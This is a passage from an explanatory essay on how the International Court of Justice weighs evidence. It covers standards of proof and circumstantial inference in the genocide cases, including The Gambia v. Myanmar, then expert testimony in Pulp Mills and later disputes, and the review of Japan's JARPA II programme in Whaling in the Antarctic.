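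His point has large practical consequences. Under the earlier 10-kilogram mercury limit, with a standard error of 2 kilograms, an estimate just above 10 would prove a breach on the balance of probabilities. A court that wants to be 95% sure needs an estimate of about 13.3 kilograms, and one that wants to be 99% sure needs about 14.7. A strict standard of proof therefore has the same effect as a looser treaty limit, and the effect grows as measurements become less precise.

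A graver charge may not justify a higher standard of proof, though the Court assumes it does. Suppose a judge wants to minimize the expected harm from mistakes. If a wrongful finding of breach does harm *F* and a wrongful acquittal does harm *A*, the judge should find a breach only when its probability exceeds *F*/(*F* + *A*). The threshold is 50% if the two harms are equal and 90% if a wrongful finding is nine times worse. But a graver charge increases both harms, since wrongly clearing a state of genocide is also terrible. It justifies a higher standard only if *F* increases proportionally more than *A*. Perhaps it does, because states that fear a false condemnation can withdraw their consent to the Court, but the 2007 judgment did not make that argument.

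### How judges test a circumstantial case

Few governments write down that they intend to break a treaty, so judges must often infer the decisive fact. A sound inference starts with facts that the applicant has proved independently. The judges then list the possible explanations for those facts, including innocent ones, and ask whether the evidence rules out every reasonable explanation except the breach.

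The ICJ turned this into a formal test in its genocide cases. Blanchard (2026), in *Intervening to Make an Inference*, traces the test to the 2007 judgment, in which the Court held that a pattern of conduct proves intent to destroy a group only if it "could only point to the existence of such intent". In *Croatia v. Serbia* (2015), the Court softened the test slightly by requiring that intent be the only inference judges could *reasonably* draw. A claim therefore fails if the conduct has another plausible explanation, but not if the alternatives are far-fetched.

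| Case and allegation | Main facts the Court accepted | Rival explanation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Corfu Channel*: Albania colluded with Yugoslavia | The mines existed and were recent | Someone else laid them | Failed |
| *Corfu Channel*: Albania knew of the mines | Close watch on the coast; lookouts would have seen the work | Secret minelaying, which the experts ruled out | Succeeded |
| *Oil Platforms*: Iran mined a US warship | Nearby mines matched Iranian serial numbers | Iraq was also laying mines | Failed |
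| *Bosnia v. Serbia*: genocide outside Srebrenica | Mass killings and abuse in camps | An aim of driving people out | Failed |
| *Croatia v. Serbia*: genocide in Croatia | Killings and ill-treatment | Expulsion, or punishment of an enemy | Failed |
| *The Gambia v. Myanmar*: genocide in 2017 | Killings, sexual violence, burned villages | Counter-insurgency, expulsion or punishment | Succeeded, nine to six |

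Bosnia's claim that Serbia itself committed genocide at Srebrenica is not in the table because it failed at an earlier step. Bosnia proved the killings and their purpose, but not the facts that would have tied them to Serbia's government.

In 1949 Britain failed to prove that Albania had colluded in laying mines in the Corfu Channel, but it won on Albania's failure to warn ships about them. In 2007 Bosnia failed to prove that Serbia had committed genocide, but it won on Serbia's failure to prevent it. Applicants can choose what to allege, and they can prove a breach of a duty to warn, prevent or report without proving who gave the order.

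How facts support a conclusion matters more than how many there are. If an argument needs five independent facts to be true and each is 90% likely, the whole argument is only 59% likely. But if five independent pieces of evidence each support the same conclusion, and each is twice as likely to exist if the conclusion is true as if it is false, together they raise a judge's confidence in it from 50% to about 97%. Evidence that is equally likely under two explanations cannot help a judge choose between them, however much of it there is. No ICJ judge works with such numbers, but the Court divided in 2026 over something close to this last point.

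### The Gambia v. Myanmar

The strict tests seemed to make it hard for The Gambia to prove its case. Before the judgment, Opinio Juris argued that the tests were "structurally designed to make genocide findings institutionally rare". At the January hearings, Judges Hilary Charlesworth and Mohammed Hmoud asked both sides about the standard of proof for states as opposed to individuals. *The Gambia v. Myanmar and the Nature of Genocidal "Intent to Destroy"* (Opinio Juris, 2026) describes this as a recurring issue in the pleadings.

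In *Did the Court Change its Approach to Defining or Proving Genocidal Intent* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the international lawyer Marko Milanovic notes that the majority kept the "fully conclusive" standard although Charlesworth had invited it to reconsider. He considers this standard the same for practical purposes as "beyond a reasonable doubt", a phrase the Court had avoided because of its association with criminal trials.

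Much of The Gambia's factual case came from UN investigators. *Genocide in Myanmar*, an article on the news site JusticeInfo, reports that the UN's Fact-Finding Mission had spoken to more than 1,200 victims, witnesses, perpetrators and former officials. It also lists satellite imagery, authenticated video, internal Myanmar documents and public admissions by officials as evidence. Myanmar's lead counsel, Christopher Staker, attacked the mission's lower standard of proof and told the Court that The Gambia had used only 12 of the IIMM's witness statements, according to CNI Myanmar's *Myanmar argues Gambia's statements do not meet evidentiary standards* (2026).

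Because the mission's standard was "reasonable grounds to believe", the judges treated its findings with some caution but did not exclude them. They examined how the mission had worked, found its method rigorous, and considered the mission more credible on the whole than similar sources in earlier cases, as Milanovic recounts on EJIL: Talk!. The IIMM had collected its material with the criminal standard in mind. Aceris Law's *ICJ Finds Myanmar Responsible For Rohingya Genocide* (2026) adds that the Court gave no probative value to anyone else's legal conclusions. It relied on the investigators for facts and decided for itself whether those facts amounted to genocide.

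The judges read the different kinds of evidence together, as Akin explains, rather than asking whether each alone proved the case. That makes sense because the weaknesses of each kind differ. A satellite image can show that a village burned and roughly when, but not who lit the fire. A survivor can say who did it but may be mistaken or have an interest in the outcome. When the survivor's date and place match the image, each makes the other more credible. The Court accepted that about 392 villages had been wholly or partly destroyed. It also considered an estimate of at least 10,000 deaths to be supported, but did not set a total.

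The Court returned to the rule from 1949 for matters that only Myanmar could know about. The judges allowed themselves "more liberal recourse to inferences of fact" because Myanmar controlled the relevant information, had denied investigators access and had not properly investigated its own forces. President Yuji Iwasawa also said in court that Myanmar had burned bodies and cleared the sites of the killings, according to Davar's *בית הדין הבינלאומי לצדק בהאג*, an Israeli news report.

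Just Security noted before the hearings that Myanmar had suggested earlier in the case that it intended to deport the Rohingya, but now seemed about to rely on counter-terrorism instead. The International Court of Justice spent 25 paragraphs on rival explanations of Myanmar's conduct. It accepted that the Arakan Rohingya Salvation Army, an armed group, had attacked at least 30 security posts on 25 August 2017, and that credible evidence linked the group to violence against civilians. But Iwasawa said that the execution of men and boys, widespread sexual violence, the targeting of babies, the methodical burning of villages and attacks on fleeing civilians were "not consistent with an intent to conduct counterinsurgency operations", as quoted in WGCU's *The U.N.'s top court rules Myanmar committed genocide against the Rohingya* (2026).

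The Court rejected punishment as an explanation because of the scale and nature of the violence, which Iwasawa said "went well beyond what would be required to punish the population" (Regan, *UN top court finds Myanmar guilty of committing genocide against Rohingya minority*). Expulsion is harder to rule out, since more than 700,000 people fled to Bangladesh. The attacks on people who were already leaving are probably the strongest evidence against it, because an army that only wants people gone has little reason to shoot them as they leave.

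The majority also held that genocidal intent need not be a state's only aim. According to Verfassungsblog (2026), Myanmar had earlier appeared to argue that any reasonable alternative explanation defeats the claim. But an alternative can be reasonable without excluding genocidal intent. An army can want both to defeat insurgents and to destroy a population, so evidence of the first aim does not by itself rule out the second. Klamberg (2026), in *The Only Reasonable Inference*, observes that all the judges agreed on this point but disagreed on which inferences the evidence allowed. He wants courts to ask whether the evidence supports each alternative, and then whether that alternative excludes genocidal intent.

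Six judges dissented jointly. According to *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained*, an online guide to the judgment and the dissent, they had no doubt that Myanmar's forces had committed serious human rights violations, but they thought forced displacement and collective punishment were each a reasonable explanation for them. Akin reports that they also accused the majority of diluting the threshold by piling up contextual material. The majority had counted long-standing discrimination, military-sponsored hate speech, earlier operations and the resettlement of Rohingya land, along with the violence itself.

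The dissenters have a point about part of this list. Discriminatory laws and the resettlement of emptied land are what one would expect from a government that wants to drive a minority out, so they do little to show that it wanted to destroy the minority, though they do help to rule out pure counter-insurgency. The case for destruction over expulsion rests on a smaller group of facts, mainly the killing of children, the sexual violence and the attacks on people in flight. Whether those facts leave the judges "fully convinced" is a matter of judgment, and the Court split nine to six on the same file. Outside the Court, Cohen and Shany (2026) argue in *Gambia v. Myanmar* that the new approach makes genocide hard to tell apart from ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity.

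The majority did not find every claim proved by inference. It found that The Gambia had not conclusively proved one of the four alleged types of genocidal act, imposing living conditions meant to destroy the group. The incitement claim failed by fourteen votes to one, although the military had run a co-ordinated Facebook network against the Rohingya. The judges were not convinced that the people who wrote the network's posts had the specific intent to destroy the group, or that readers had understood the posts that way.

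### Does a gap in the evidence shift the burden of proof?

Since 1949 the Court has held that the accuser bears the burden of proof, even when the accused state controls the evidence. That control only changes how the accuser may prove its case. In 2026 the Court repeated that Myanmar did not have to disprove genocide.

The difference matters when the evidence is evenly balanced. Suppose an applicant proves that a factory ran its furnaces all night, which fits both a forbidden process and a permitted one, and the respondent refuses to produce its logs. If the respondent had the burden of proof, it would lose. Under the Court's rule it wins, unless something else makes the forbidden process the only reasonable explanation. The respondent does face growing pressure as the applicant's evidence improves, though. Once the proven facts point mostly to a violation, only the respondent can supply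 an innocent explanation, and it is more likely to lose if it stays silent. Critics who say that the burden moves in practice are describing this pressure, which is real but also exists in any ordinary trial.

How much a refusal to hand over evidence should count depends on how often innocent states refuse. If a guilty state would withhold its logs 90% of the time and an innocent one 60% of the time, because of commercial or military secrets, a refusal should raise a judge's estimate of guilt only from 50% to 60%. If an innocent state would withhold them 10% of the time, the same refusal should raise it to 90%. Navies routinely keep orders secret, which makes the Court's restraint towards Britain in 1949 fairly easy to defend. An innocent army has much less reason to burn bodies, so burning them should count for more. The minutes of Serbia's defence council fall somewhere between, because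 governments do protect such records but Serbia had already shown these to another international court.

The Court has openly shifted the burden of proof in a few situations. In 2010 it ruled on Guinea's complaint that the Congo had detained and expelled a Guinean citizen, Ahmadou Sadio Diallo, without the proper safeguards. It said the usual rule was not absolute, because a person can hardly prove that officials never gave him something, while the officials can normally produce the paperwork. In 2022, when assessing the compensation Uganda owed the Congo, the Court required Uganda to show that particular injuries in Ituri, a district Uganda had occupied, were not caused by its failures there. The Court had already found Uganda in breach, so the shift affected only the amount of compensation.

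The Court could also deal with missing evidence by holding Myanmar responsible for breaching the 2020 order to preserve it, without deciding what the lost evidence would have shown. Such an order covers only what a state does after the Court makes it, and the Court made this one more than two years after the villages burned.

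## Conflicting scientific testimony: Pulp Mills and what followed

In 2006 Argentina sued Uruguay at the ICJ over two pulp mills on the river that forms their border. Both governments filed extensive scientific evidence, and their experts contradicted one another on most of the important points. Some of the Court's own judges strongly criticized how it handled this conflicting evidence, and its practice has changed considerably since.

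### The treaty and the mills

Argentina and Uruguay signed the Statute of the River Uruguay in 1975. The treaty set up a joint commission, known by its Spanish initials, CARU, and included a compromissory clause, which let either country take disputes about the treaty to the International Court of Justice. A Spanish company, ENCE, planned one mill near the Uruguayan town of Fray Bentos but abandoned the site in 2006. A Finnish company, Botnia, built the other, called Orion, which *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay* (Payne 2010) describes as one of the largest in the world. Orion opened in November 2007, while the case was pending.

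Argentina made two kinds of claim. The procedural claims concerned the steps a state must take before it builds. The state must first tell CARU, which has 30 days to decide whether the plan might cause significant damage to the other country. Unless CARU clears the plan, the state must send the other government enough technical data to assess it. That government then has 180 days to object, and an objection starts 180 days of negotiation. Greenwood points out that each country has one vote in CARU and that there is no tie-breaker, so the commission cannot settle a scientific disagreement between the two governments.

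The substantive claims concerned pollution, which the treaty defines as putting substances with "harmful effects" into the water. The Court held that Uruguay had to act with due diligence, not guarantee a clean river. Due diligence meant adopting suitable rules, enforcing them and assessing a project's environmental impact in advance.

In *Case Concerning Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)* (2010), the International Court of Justice found by thirteen votes to one that Uruguay had broken the procedural rules. Uruguay had granted the first environmental permits before giving CARU the required information and authorised construction before the negotiations ended. The judges needed only dated official documents to establish this. By eleven votes to three, they found that Argentina had not proved a breach of the rules on pollution.

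Argentina wanted Uruguay to dismantle the mill. The Court refused to order this, so the mill kept running. The Court reasoned that the treaty let Uruguay build at its own risk once negotiations had failed, and that declaring a breach was a sufficient remedy.

### Phosphorus and the algal bloom

Phosphorus feeds algae, and too much of it can cause a bloom that makes water unsafe for swimming or drinking. Argentina and Uruguay agreed that the river already contained a lot of phosphorus. Uruguay put the total entering the river at about 19,000 tonnes a year, of which the mill contributed about 15 tonnes in 2008, or 0.08%. Argentina did not dispute these figures.

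Neither CARU nor Argentina had set a limit for phosphorus, so the Court used Uruguay's regulations. These allow 5 milligrams per litre in factory waste water and 0.025 milligrams per litre in river water used for drinking or bathing. The mill's waste water averaged 0.59 milligrams per litre in 2008, about an eighth of the waste water limit. The river exceeded the river water limit, but its phosphorus content had been high before the mill opened. The Court considered the mill's share insignificant, and it also took into account Uruguay's plan to compensate by treating sewage from Fray Bentos.

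Argentina blamed the mill for the algal bloom of 4 February 2009, citing satellite images of chlorophyll in the water and products from the mill's waste water that Argentine scientists had found in the algae. Uruguay replied that the bloom could have started far upstream, and that its most likely cause was extra sewage from visitors to the yearly carnival in Gualeguaychú, on the Argentine side. Both sides accepted that blooms depend on warm water, abundant nutrients and slow or reversed flow. The Court noted this agreement, then found that Argentina had not established the cause to the Court's satisfaction. It did not explain why the satellite images and chemical evidence were insufficient.

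The mill's 0.08% share of the phosphorus does not settle this question, because it is an average over a whole river and a whole year. A bloom happens in one place over a few days, so its risk depends on how much the river has diluted the waste water by the time it gets there. For a wetland a few kilometres upstream, which the waste water could reach when the current reversed, Uruguay expected a dilution of 1,000 to 1. The mill's average waste water would add about 0.0006 milligrams of phosphorus per litre there, which is negligible. At a dilution of 24 to 1, the same waste water would reach the limit of 0.025 milligrams per litre by itself.

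The experts disagreed about the river's current. Argentina's team measured it with sonar for about a year and fed the results into a three-dimensional model, with speed and direction at ten depths. Botnia used a two-dimensional model, which averages over depth and so cannot show surface water moving one way while deeper water moves another. EcoMetrix, a consultancy working for the mill's lender, used both kinds of model.

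The Court saw "no need" to examine which model was better. It reasoned that CARU must have considered the river's capacity to absorb waste when it set its water-quality standards, and that Argentina had not shown that the mill exceeded those standards. This was a sensible way to avoid the dispute for pollutants that CARU had regulated, but it was much less helpful for phosphorus, which had no CARU standard.

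### How the judges chose between the studies

Uruguay suggested that the Court treat reports the parties had paid for with caution and give "special weight" to those commissioned by the International Finance Corporation (IFC), the World Bank's arm for lending to companies. The IFC had hired EcoMetrix, but its independence was open to question because it had also helped to finance the mill and so had some interest in hearing that the project was sound. Argentina suggested that the Court consider both the author's independence and the quality of each report, including its data and the clarity of its reasoning.

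The Court declined to rank the reports. It said it would "principally weigh and evaluate the data, rather than the conflicting interpretations" of the experts. In practice, it looked for a numerical limit in the treaty rules or national law, compared the measurements with it, and asked whether the evidence linked any excess to the mill.

| Substance | Argentina's evidence | The Court's answer |
|---|---|---|
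| Dissolved oxygen | An average of 3.8 mg per litre, below CARU's minimum of 5.6 | Unproved; other data, including Argentina's, showed normal levels |
| Phenolic substances | Average levels had tripled | The river had often exceeded the limit before the mill opened |
| Nonylphenols (from some detergents) | The highest readings were near the mill | No clear link; Uruguay denied that the mill used them |
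| Dioxins and furans | High levels in one fish | No clear link; Uruguay noted that the species migrates widely |
| Chlorinated organic compounds | 13 mg per litre in the waste water one day, against a limit of 6 | No evidence of more than an isolated episode |

The oxygen claim shows this method at its best, because the judges did not need an outside expert to spot Argentina's mistake. Argentina had taken its figure from a column headed *oxidabilidad* in a Uruguayan water company's report. Uruguay explained that the word refers to demand for oxygen, so a low number indicates good water quality. The judges checked the claim against three other sets of measurements, one of them from Argentina's own scientists, and found that they agreed with each other.

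The method is weaker when the measurements themselves are hard to compare. *Declaration of Judge Yusuf* notes that the two sides measured the river's flow at different stations, depths and dates, and sampled the water in different ways. Deciding whether two such measurements describe the same thing is already an interpretation. Yusuf voted with the majority but thought the Court should have had expert help.

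### Precaution and the burden of proof

Argentina also argued that Uruguay should have to prove the mill was safe. It relied on the precautionary approach, the principle that a lack of full scientific certainty does not justify delaying protection against serious harm. Alternatively, it said the treaty placed the burden of proof equally on both sides.

The International Court of Justice rejected both arguments. It accepted that precaution might be relevant to interpreting the treaty, but held that this did not shift the burden of proof to Uruguay. Argentina still had to prove its allegations, although Uruguay should co-operate by providing any evidence it had.

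Argentina's burden of proof probably made no difference for the annual phosphorus figures, because Uruguay had good evidence that the mill added very little. It may well have decided the question of the algal bloom, where Argentina lost because neither side had proved its explanation. Treaty drafters who want the opposite result should write it into the text.

Argentina also complained that Uruguay had far better access to the facts, much as Britain had said of Albania in the Corfu Channel case. The Court disagreed, because Argentina had run its own monitoring programme for about a year and a half and could read Uruguay's data during the case or in published reports. A state that can take samples on its own side of the border will struggle to get the leniency on proof that Britain received. That leniency is easier to justify when the disputed activity leaves no trace outside the building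 where it happens.

### Scientists who spoke as lawyers

Three scientists addressed the judges at the 2009 hearings. Howard Wheater, a hydrologist at Imperial College London, and Juan Carlos Colombo, an environmental chemist at the National University of La Plata, spoke for Argentina. Neil McCubbin, an engineer, spoke for Uruguay. All three appeared as members of the legal teams, a role known as expert counsel.

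Counsel's job is to win the case, and unlike an expert witness, counsel takes no oath and faces no questions from the other side's lawyers. Uruguay therefore could not cross-examine Colombo about the monitoring report that bears his name, and Argentina could not cross-examine McCubbin.

The Court said it "would have found it more useful" if the parties had presented these people as expert witnesses. It added that anyone giving evidence from scientific knowledge should be open to questioning. The wording was mild, but the point was new and clear. Greenwood was blunter, calling the practice "both unhelpful to the Court and unfair to the other Party", especially where the speaker had helped to write the reports in evidence. Since both governments had done it, he thought the unfairness largely cancelled out in this case. The judges still lost the chance to hear each scientist's claims tested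 under questioning.

### The dissent

The sharpest criticism came from Judges Awn Al-Khasawneh of Jordan and Bruno Simma of Germany. In their joint dissenting opinion, they agreed that Uruguay had broken the procedural rules but voted against the finding on pollution. They argued that the Court's method was so poor that nobody could know who was right, and did not say that Argentina had proved its case.

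Judges Al-Khasawneh and Simma argued in their joint dissent that judges without expert help cannot assess whether a two- or three-dimensional model suits a river, or trace the causes of an algal bloom. They thought the majority had asked "a few token questions" and then used the burden of proof to dispose of issues it did not fully understand.

The dissenters thought the Court had two better options. It could have told the parties to bring their experts to the hearing as witnesses, so that lawyers and judges could question them, or it could have appointed its own experts under Article 50 of its Statute. The Rules do not provide for cross-examining court-appointed experts, but the parties must have a chance to comment on their report. The dissenters preferred the second option but said either would have been enough.

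The dissenters objected to a third practice, the Court's undisclosed use of experts. Robert Jennings, a former President of the Court, had written that it "not infrequently" used map-makers, hydrographers and other specialists without telling the parties. The Court's Registrar, its chief administrator, had described them as temporary staff who swear an oath of confidentiality and whose conclusions never become public. Parties cannot correct mistakes in reports they do not know exist. The dissenters called these specialists "experts fantômes", or phantom experts. They could forgive the practice when the advice concerned the scientific margins of a case, but not when the case depended on it.

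The dissenters pointed to the World Trade Organization to show that other courts handle technical evidence better. Its panels usually appoint three to six experts, who answer written questions and then attend a meeting where both governments can respond. Panels have done this even when the parties considered it unnecessary. An arbitral tribunal in a maritime dispute between Guyana and Suriname had likewise appointed a hydrographer and let both sides comment on his report.

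Yusuf agreed about Article 50 and responded to the worry that experts would take over the judges' job. He said experts would explain facts and check methods, while the judges would still decide how much weight the evidence deserved. He also said the Court should first identify the questions on which it needs help, rather than hand over the whole file. In this case, the list might have been quite short, with the dilution of the waste water and the cause of the bloom at the top.

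### In defence of the majority

Greenwood was "in full agreement" with how the Court assessed the evidence, and he endorsed the separate opinion of Judge Kenneth Keith of New Zealand on the same point. This view is defensible.

The judges had to decide whether Argentina had proved a breach, not understand everything about the river. For several pollutants, the figures that mattered were not in dispute. Argentina did not contest the measurements of phosphorus in the mill's waste water, for example, and an independent hydrologist would not have changed them. Outside experts might also have concluded that nobody could tell, a year or more later, what caused a bloom that disappeared soon after it began, in which case Argentina would still have lost.

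The dissenters' best reply is that experts may be able to settle a question that judges cannot, and that only an expert can say whether this is so. They seem to be right about the bloom and the competing models, while the majority seems to be right about most of the other pollutants. The dissent is less convincing as a reason to vote against the whole finding on pollution, because the Court could compare most of the discharges with a limit by simple arithmetic.

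The dissenters also argued that if Uruguay had consulted Argentina on time, the two governments might have chosen a better site for the mill, and that Uruguay's failure to do so made it impossible to know. The majority treated procedural and substantive breaches as separate, so Uruguay faced almost no consequences for skipping the stage at which scientists could have compared sites before construction began.

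### Questioning the experts

Governments followed the Court's suggestion in Pulp Mills that scientific experts testify as witnesses rather than appear as counsel. In 2013, in the dispute over Japan's Antarctic whaling, both sides called scientists as witnesses and cross-examined each other's.

The Court then began to ask for expert testimony on its own initiative. Costa Rica and Nicaragua had sued each other over activities along the San Juan River, and before the 2015 hearings the judges told both governments that it would be useful to hear the experts whose reports they had filed. The experts submitted written statements before the hearings, then answered questions from the other side.

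Nicaragua complained that a road Costa Rica had built beside the river was washing sediment into it. Nicaragua's experts estimated 190,000 to 250,000 tonnes a year, while Costa Rica's estimated about 75,000. The river's total load was roughly 13 million tonnes a year. In its judgment of December 2015, the Court did not choose between the estimates. It observed that the road contributed at most 2% of the total, even on Nicaragua's figures, and that the natural load varied a great deal. It therefore found that Nicaragua had not proved significant harm.

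Judges can handle disagreement between experts well by taking the estimate least favourable to the respondent and checking whether the applicant would win on it. If it would not, they do not need to decide who is right. This works only if the experts have put their claims into comparable numbers, which questioning helps to achieve. In the Costa Rica road case, as in Pulp Mills, the applicant failed to prove harm but won on procedure, because Costa Rica had not carried out an environmental impact assessment before building the road.

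The Silala case concerned a river that rises in Bolivia and flows into Chile. Bolivia had claimed that the water reached Chile only because of channels a railway company dug in the 1920s, and Chile sued in 2016 to establish that the Silala was an ordinary international river. Bolivia hired a Danish hydraulics institute, which found through modelling that much of the water would cross the border without the channels. The two sides' experts agreed on the basic hydrology but disagreed about how much the channels added. The Danish team put it at roughly a tenth to a third of the surface flow, while Chile's experts thought it was far less. By the 2022 hearings, Bolivia accepted that the Silala was an international river.

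Howard Wheater, who had spoken as counsel for Argentina in 2009, testified as one of Chile's experts, so Bolivia's lawyers could question him.

In December 2022 the judges held that most of the claims no longer had any object, leaving little to decide. The Court had ended the nuclear tests cases on the same ground in 1974. The governments had gone to court over a factual question, and their own scientists had largely answered it, though some lawyers found the outcome disappointing. The result also depended on Bolivia's willingness to file a report that damaged its original position.

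The Gambia used the same channel in January 2026, when it called an expert to testify against Myanmar.

### Experts chosen by the Court

When Yusuf wrote in 2010, the Court had used Article 50 in only two cases, on the Corfu Channel mines and on a maritime boundary between Canada and the United States. The Court has since used it in two more.

In 2016 the Court appointed two geomorphologists, Eric Fouache of France and Francisco Gutiérrez of Spain, to help it determine where the land border between Costa Rica and Nicaragua met the Caribbean, on a stretch of coast that the sea was rapidly reshaping. They visited the site twice, and both governments could comment on their report. The experts found that no water channel still connected the river to a nearby lagoon. The Court adopted this finding in its 2018 judgment and gave Costa Rica the beach, while Nicaragua kept the lagoon and the sandbar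 in front of it.

That task was ideal for court-appointed experts because they could go and look. The next was far less straightforward. In 2005 the Court had held Uganda responsible for unlawful acts during its invasion of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and it later had to decide how much Uganda owed. The Congo asked for more than $11 billion, including compensation for 180,000 civilian deaths, but had individual records for very few of them.

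In October 2020 the Court appointed four experts. It asked them to estimate how many civilians were killed and the usual scale of compensation for a death, the quantity and value of looted gold, diamonds, timber and other resources, and the cost of damaged property. Uganda objected that this would relieve the Congo of its duty to prove its own losses. The experts reported in ten weeks, and both governments questioned them at hearings in April 2021.

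Two of the experts gave very different figures for the deaths. Debarati Guha-Sapir, an epidemiologist, used mortality surveys to estimate almost five million deaths above the normal number. Henrik Urdal, a conflict researcher, used a database of recorded violent events to estimate that about 14,700 civilians were killed directly. The figures are compatible because the first includes people who died of disease and hunger anywhere in the conflict zone, while the second counts only recorded killings and so is probably too low.

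The choice between them was mainly legal, since the Congo was claiming for direct killings and Uganda was not responsible for every death in a war that involved several armies. On 9 February 2022, the Court estimated that Uganda owed compensation for 10,000 to 15,000 deaths. It awarded $225 million for harm to people, $40 million for damage to property and $60 million for natural resources. The total of $325 million was about 3% of what the Congo had asked for.

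The Court relied heavily on its expert's estimates for the natural resources, but much less on the others. It described each award as a global sum, within the range the evidence suggested and adjusted for fairness, so readers cannot work out how much it awarded for each death. Appointing experts does not guarantee a transparent calculation, but here it gave the judges a rough scale. Without one, they would have had to choose between the Congo's figure and almost nothing.

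### Which channel suits which dispute

| Channel | Independence | How the other side can test it | Cost and delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert counsel | Low; part of the legal team | Only by argument in reply | Paid by the party; little delay |
| Party-appointed expert | Doubtful; chosen and paid by one side | Cross-examination, and a rival expert | Paid by each party; adds some hearing time |
| Court-appointed expert | High | Comments on the report, and questions if the Court allows them | Paid by the Court; ten weeks in 2020, about eleven months in 2016–17 |
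| Undisclosed adviser | Unknown to the parties | Not at all | Cheap and quick |

Cross-examination exposes bad reasoning and pushes experts to say what they agree on. It suits disputes in which both sides can afford good scientists and have access to similar data, so it works badly if one government is much poorer or if only one side has been inside the facility.

Court-appointed experts help most when they can go and establish a specific fact. Because these experts are independent, judges may defer to a single report even in a field where specialists disagree. The 2021 hearings reduced that risk by letting both governments question the experts, which the Rules do not require. Combining the two channels is probably the best arrangement for a hard case, though also the slowest.

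Neither channel gives the Court the power to enter a site. Fouache and Gutiérrez could inspect the coast because both governments co-operated. If a respondent refuses access, an expert can work only from the documents everyone else has.

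## A claimed scientific purpose under review: Whaling in the Antarctic

A respondent's own documents can be enough to decide a case. In 2010 Australia sued Japan at the ICJ over JARPA II, a research programme under which Japanese ships killed hundreds of whales a year in the Antarctic. Both sides agreed on roughly how many whales had died, but Japan called them scientific samples, while Australia called the science a cover for commercial whaling, which the treaty had halted. The judges had no numerical limit to apply, as they had for the pulp mill's waste water, because the treaty let each government decide how many whales could be killed for its own research. They settled the case largely by checking whether Japan's research plan was internally consistent.

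### The ban and the exemption

The detailed rules of the 1946 International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling are in an annex called the Schedule. The International Whaling Commission (IWC), in which each member state has one vote, can amend the Schedule by a three-quarters majority. A state that objects to an amendment in time is not bound by it. In 1982 the IWC set all catch limits for commercial whaling at zero. Japan objected, then withdrew its objection in 1986. The Schedule also bars factory ships from taking any large whale except minke, and bans commercial whaling in a sanctuary around Antarctica. Japan had objected to the sanctuary for minke whales, so the zero catch limit was the only one of these three rules that restricted its whaling of that species.

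Under Article VIII, any government may give its own nationals a permit to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research", with whatever limits on numbers and other conditions it "thinks fit". Whales killed under such a permit are exempt from the rest of the treaty, and the permit holder may sell the meat. The IWC's Scientific Committee, made up mostly of scientists nominated by governments, reviews proposed permits and comments on them but cannot refuse them.

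Japan began its first programme, JARPA, in the 1987–88 season, immediately after the zero limit took effect for it. Over 18 years its ships killed more than 6,700 Antarctic minke whales. JARPA II followed without a break in 2005. Its stated aims were to monitor the Antarctic ecosystem, model how whale species compete for food, track how whale stocks divide and move, and improve the management of minke stocks. In its last years JARPA had aimed to take 400 minke whales a year and no other species. JARPA II raised the annual target to 850 minke whales (plus or minus 10%) and added 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks. The new programme had no end date.

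Both states had accepted the Court's jurisdiction through optional clause declarations. Japan argued that an Australian reservation about maritime boundaries covered the dispute, but the judges rejected this unanimously because the two countries had no overlapping claims. New Zealand joined the case under Article 63.

### The test the judges adopted

For most of the case, Japan argued that the Court could intervene only if a government's decision to grant a permit was arbitrary, manifestly unreasonable or made in bad faith. Australia and New Zealand wanted the Court to decide for itself whether Japan had complied. Near the end of the hearings, Japan moved closer to their position when its counsel, Vaughan Lowe, accepted that the test was whether a state's decision was objectively reasonable, or "supported by coherent reasoning and respectable scientific evidence".

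Those words came from the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body, in a dispute about the European ban on beef from cattle treated with hormones. Under WTO rules, a government that restricts food on health grounds must assess the risk first. The Appellate Body held that a panel reviewing such an assessment should ask whether its reasoning is coherent and its evidence respectable, even if other scientists would have reached a different conclusion. The panel should neither redo the assessment nor simply accept it.

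In the International Court of Justice's *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014), the majority did not mention the WTO, but it also took a middle course. It held that a state may refuse a permit or set conditions, but whether the killing is for research "cannot depend simply on that State's perception". The judges would ask two questions:

1. Does the programme involve scientific research?
2. Is the killing "for purposes of" that research? To answer this, they would consider whether the programme's design and implementation were reasonable in relation to its stated objectives.

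A programme has to pass both tests. The Court added that it would look to the state that granted the permit to explain the objective basis for that state's decision.

The judges also would not assess the merit or importance of the objectives, or whether the design was the best possible. They would not look into officials' motives either, since governments often pursue several aims at once. An official's hope of keeping the whaling fleet employed would not make a research programme unlawful. But neither that hope nor the wish to fund the research by selling meat could justify killing more whales than the research needed.

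Japan's concession made this test much easier to adopt, because no party still defended a pure good-faith test. But the Court changed what the test applied to. *Dissenting opinion of Judge Yusuf* (2014) points out that Japan had accepted review of "a State's decision" to issue permits, whereas the majority reviewed the programme's design and implementation, including what happened at sea years later. The objection is accurate but matters less than it seems to, because Japan issued new permits every season with the same targets and knew the results of earlier seasons each time it decided.

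### Why the Court did not define science

Australia proposed a definition of scientific research based on four criteria from one of its experts, Marc Mangel, a mathematical biologist at the University of California, Santa Cruz. Mangel said that research should ask defined and achievable questions that matter for conserving whales, and that it should use appropriate methods, killing whales only when no other method can answer the question. It should also go through peer review and avoid harming whale stocks. Japan offered no definition of its own and replied that an expert's views cannot determine what a treaty means.

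The Court agreed with Japan on that point and considered each criterion in turn. Experts on both sides thought that research should start from particular questions, but they disagreed about how specific these must be. Article VIII expressly allows killing. Australia cited IWC resolutions favouring non-lethal methods, but some had passed without Japan's support, and those adopted by consensus only asked governments to consider alternatives. Peer review is common practice among scientists, but the convention has its own review by the Scientific Committee. Everyone accepted the fourth criterion, and Australia did not claim that JARPA II would harm the stocks. The judges concluded that the list mostly reflected what one expert regarded as "well-conceived scientific research", and they declined to write a definition to replace it.

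The Court was sensible to reject Mangel's definition of scientific research. Plenty of honest research is badly designed or never passes peer review, and under his definition a government could have breached the treaty merely by funding mediocre science. JARPA II easily met the first test, whether it involved scientific research. Scientific staff systematically collected and analysed data for purposes that the IWC's own guidelines recognised, and the Court found that this could "broadly be characterized" as scientific research. The outcome therefore depended on whether the whales were killed for the purposes of that research.

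### How Japan arrived at 850 whales

The International Court of Justice reconstructed Japan's sample size calculation in five steps. The researchers first chose what to measure. For minke whales, they based the sample size on six items, including pregnancy rate, age at sexual maturity and blubber thickness. They then chose how to measure each one. For example, they determined age from the ear plugs of dead whales.

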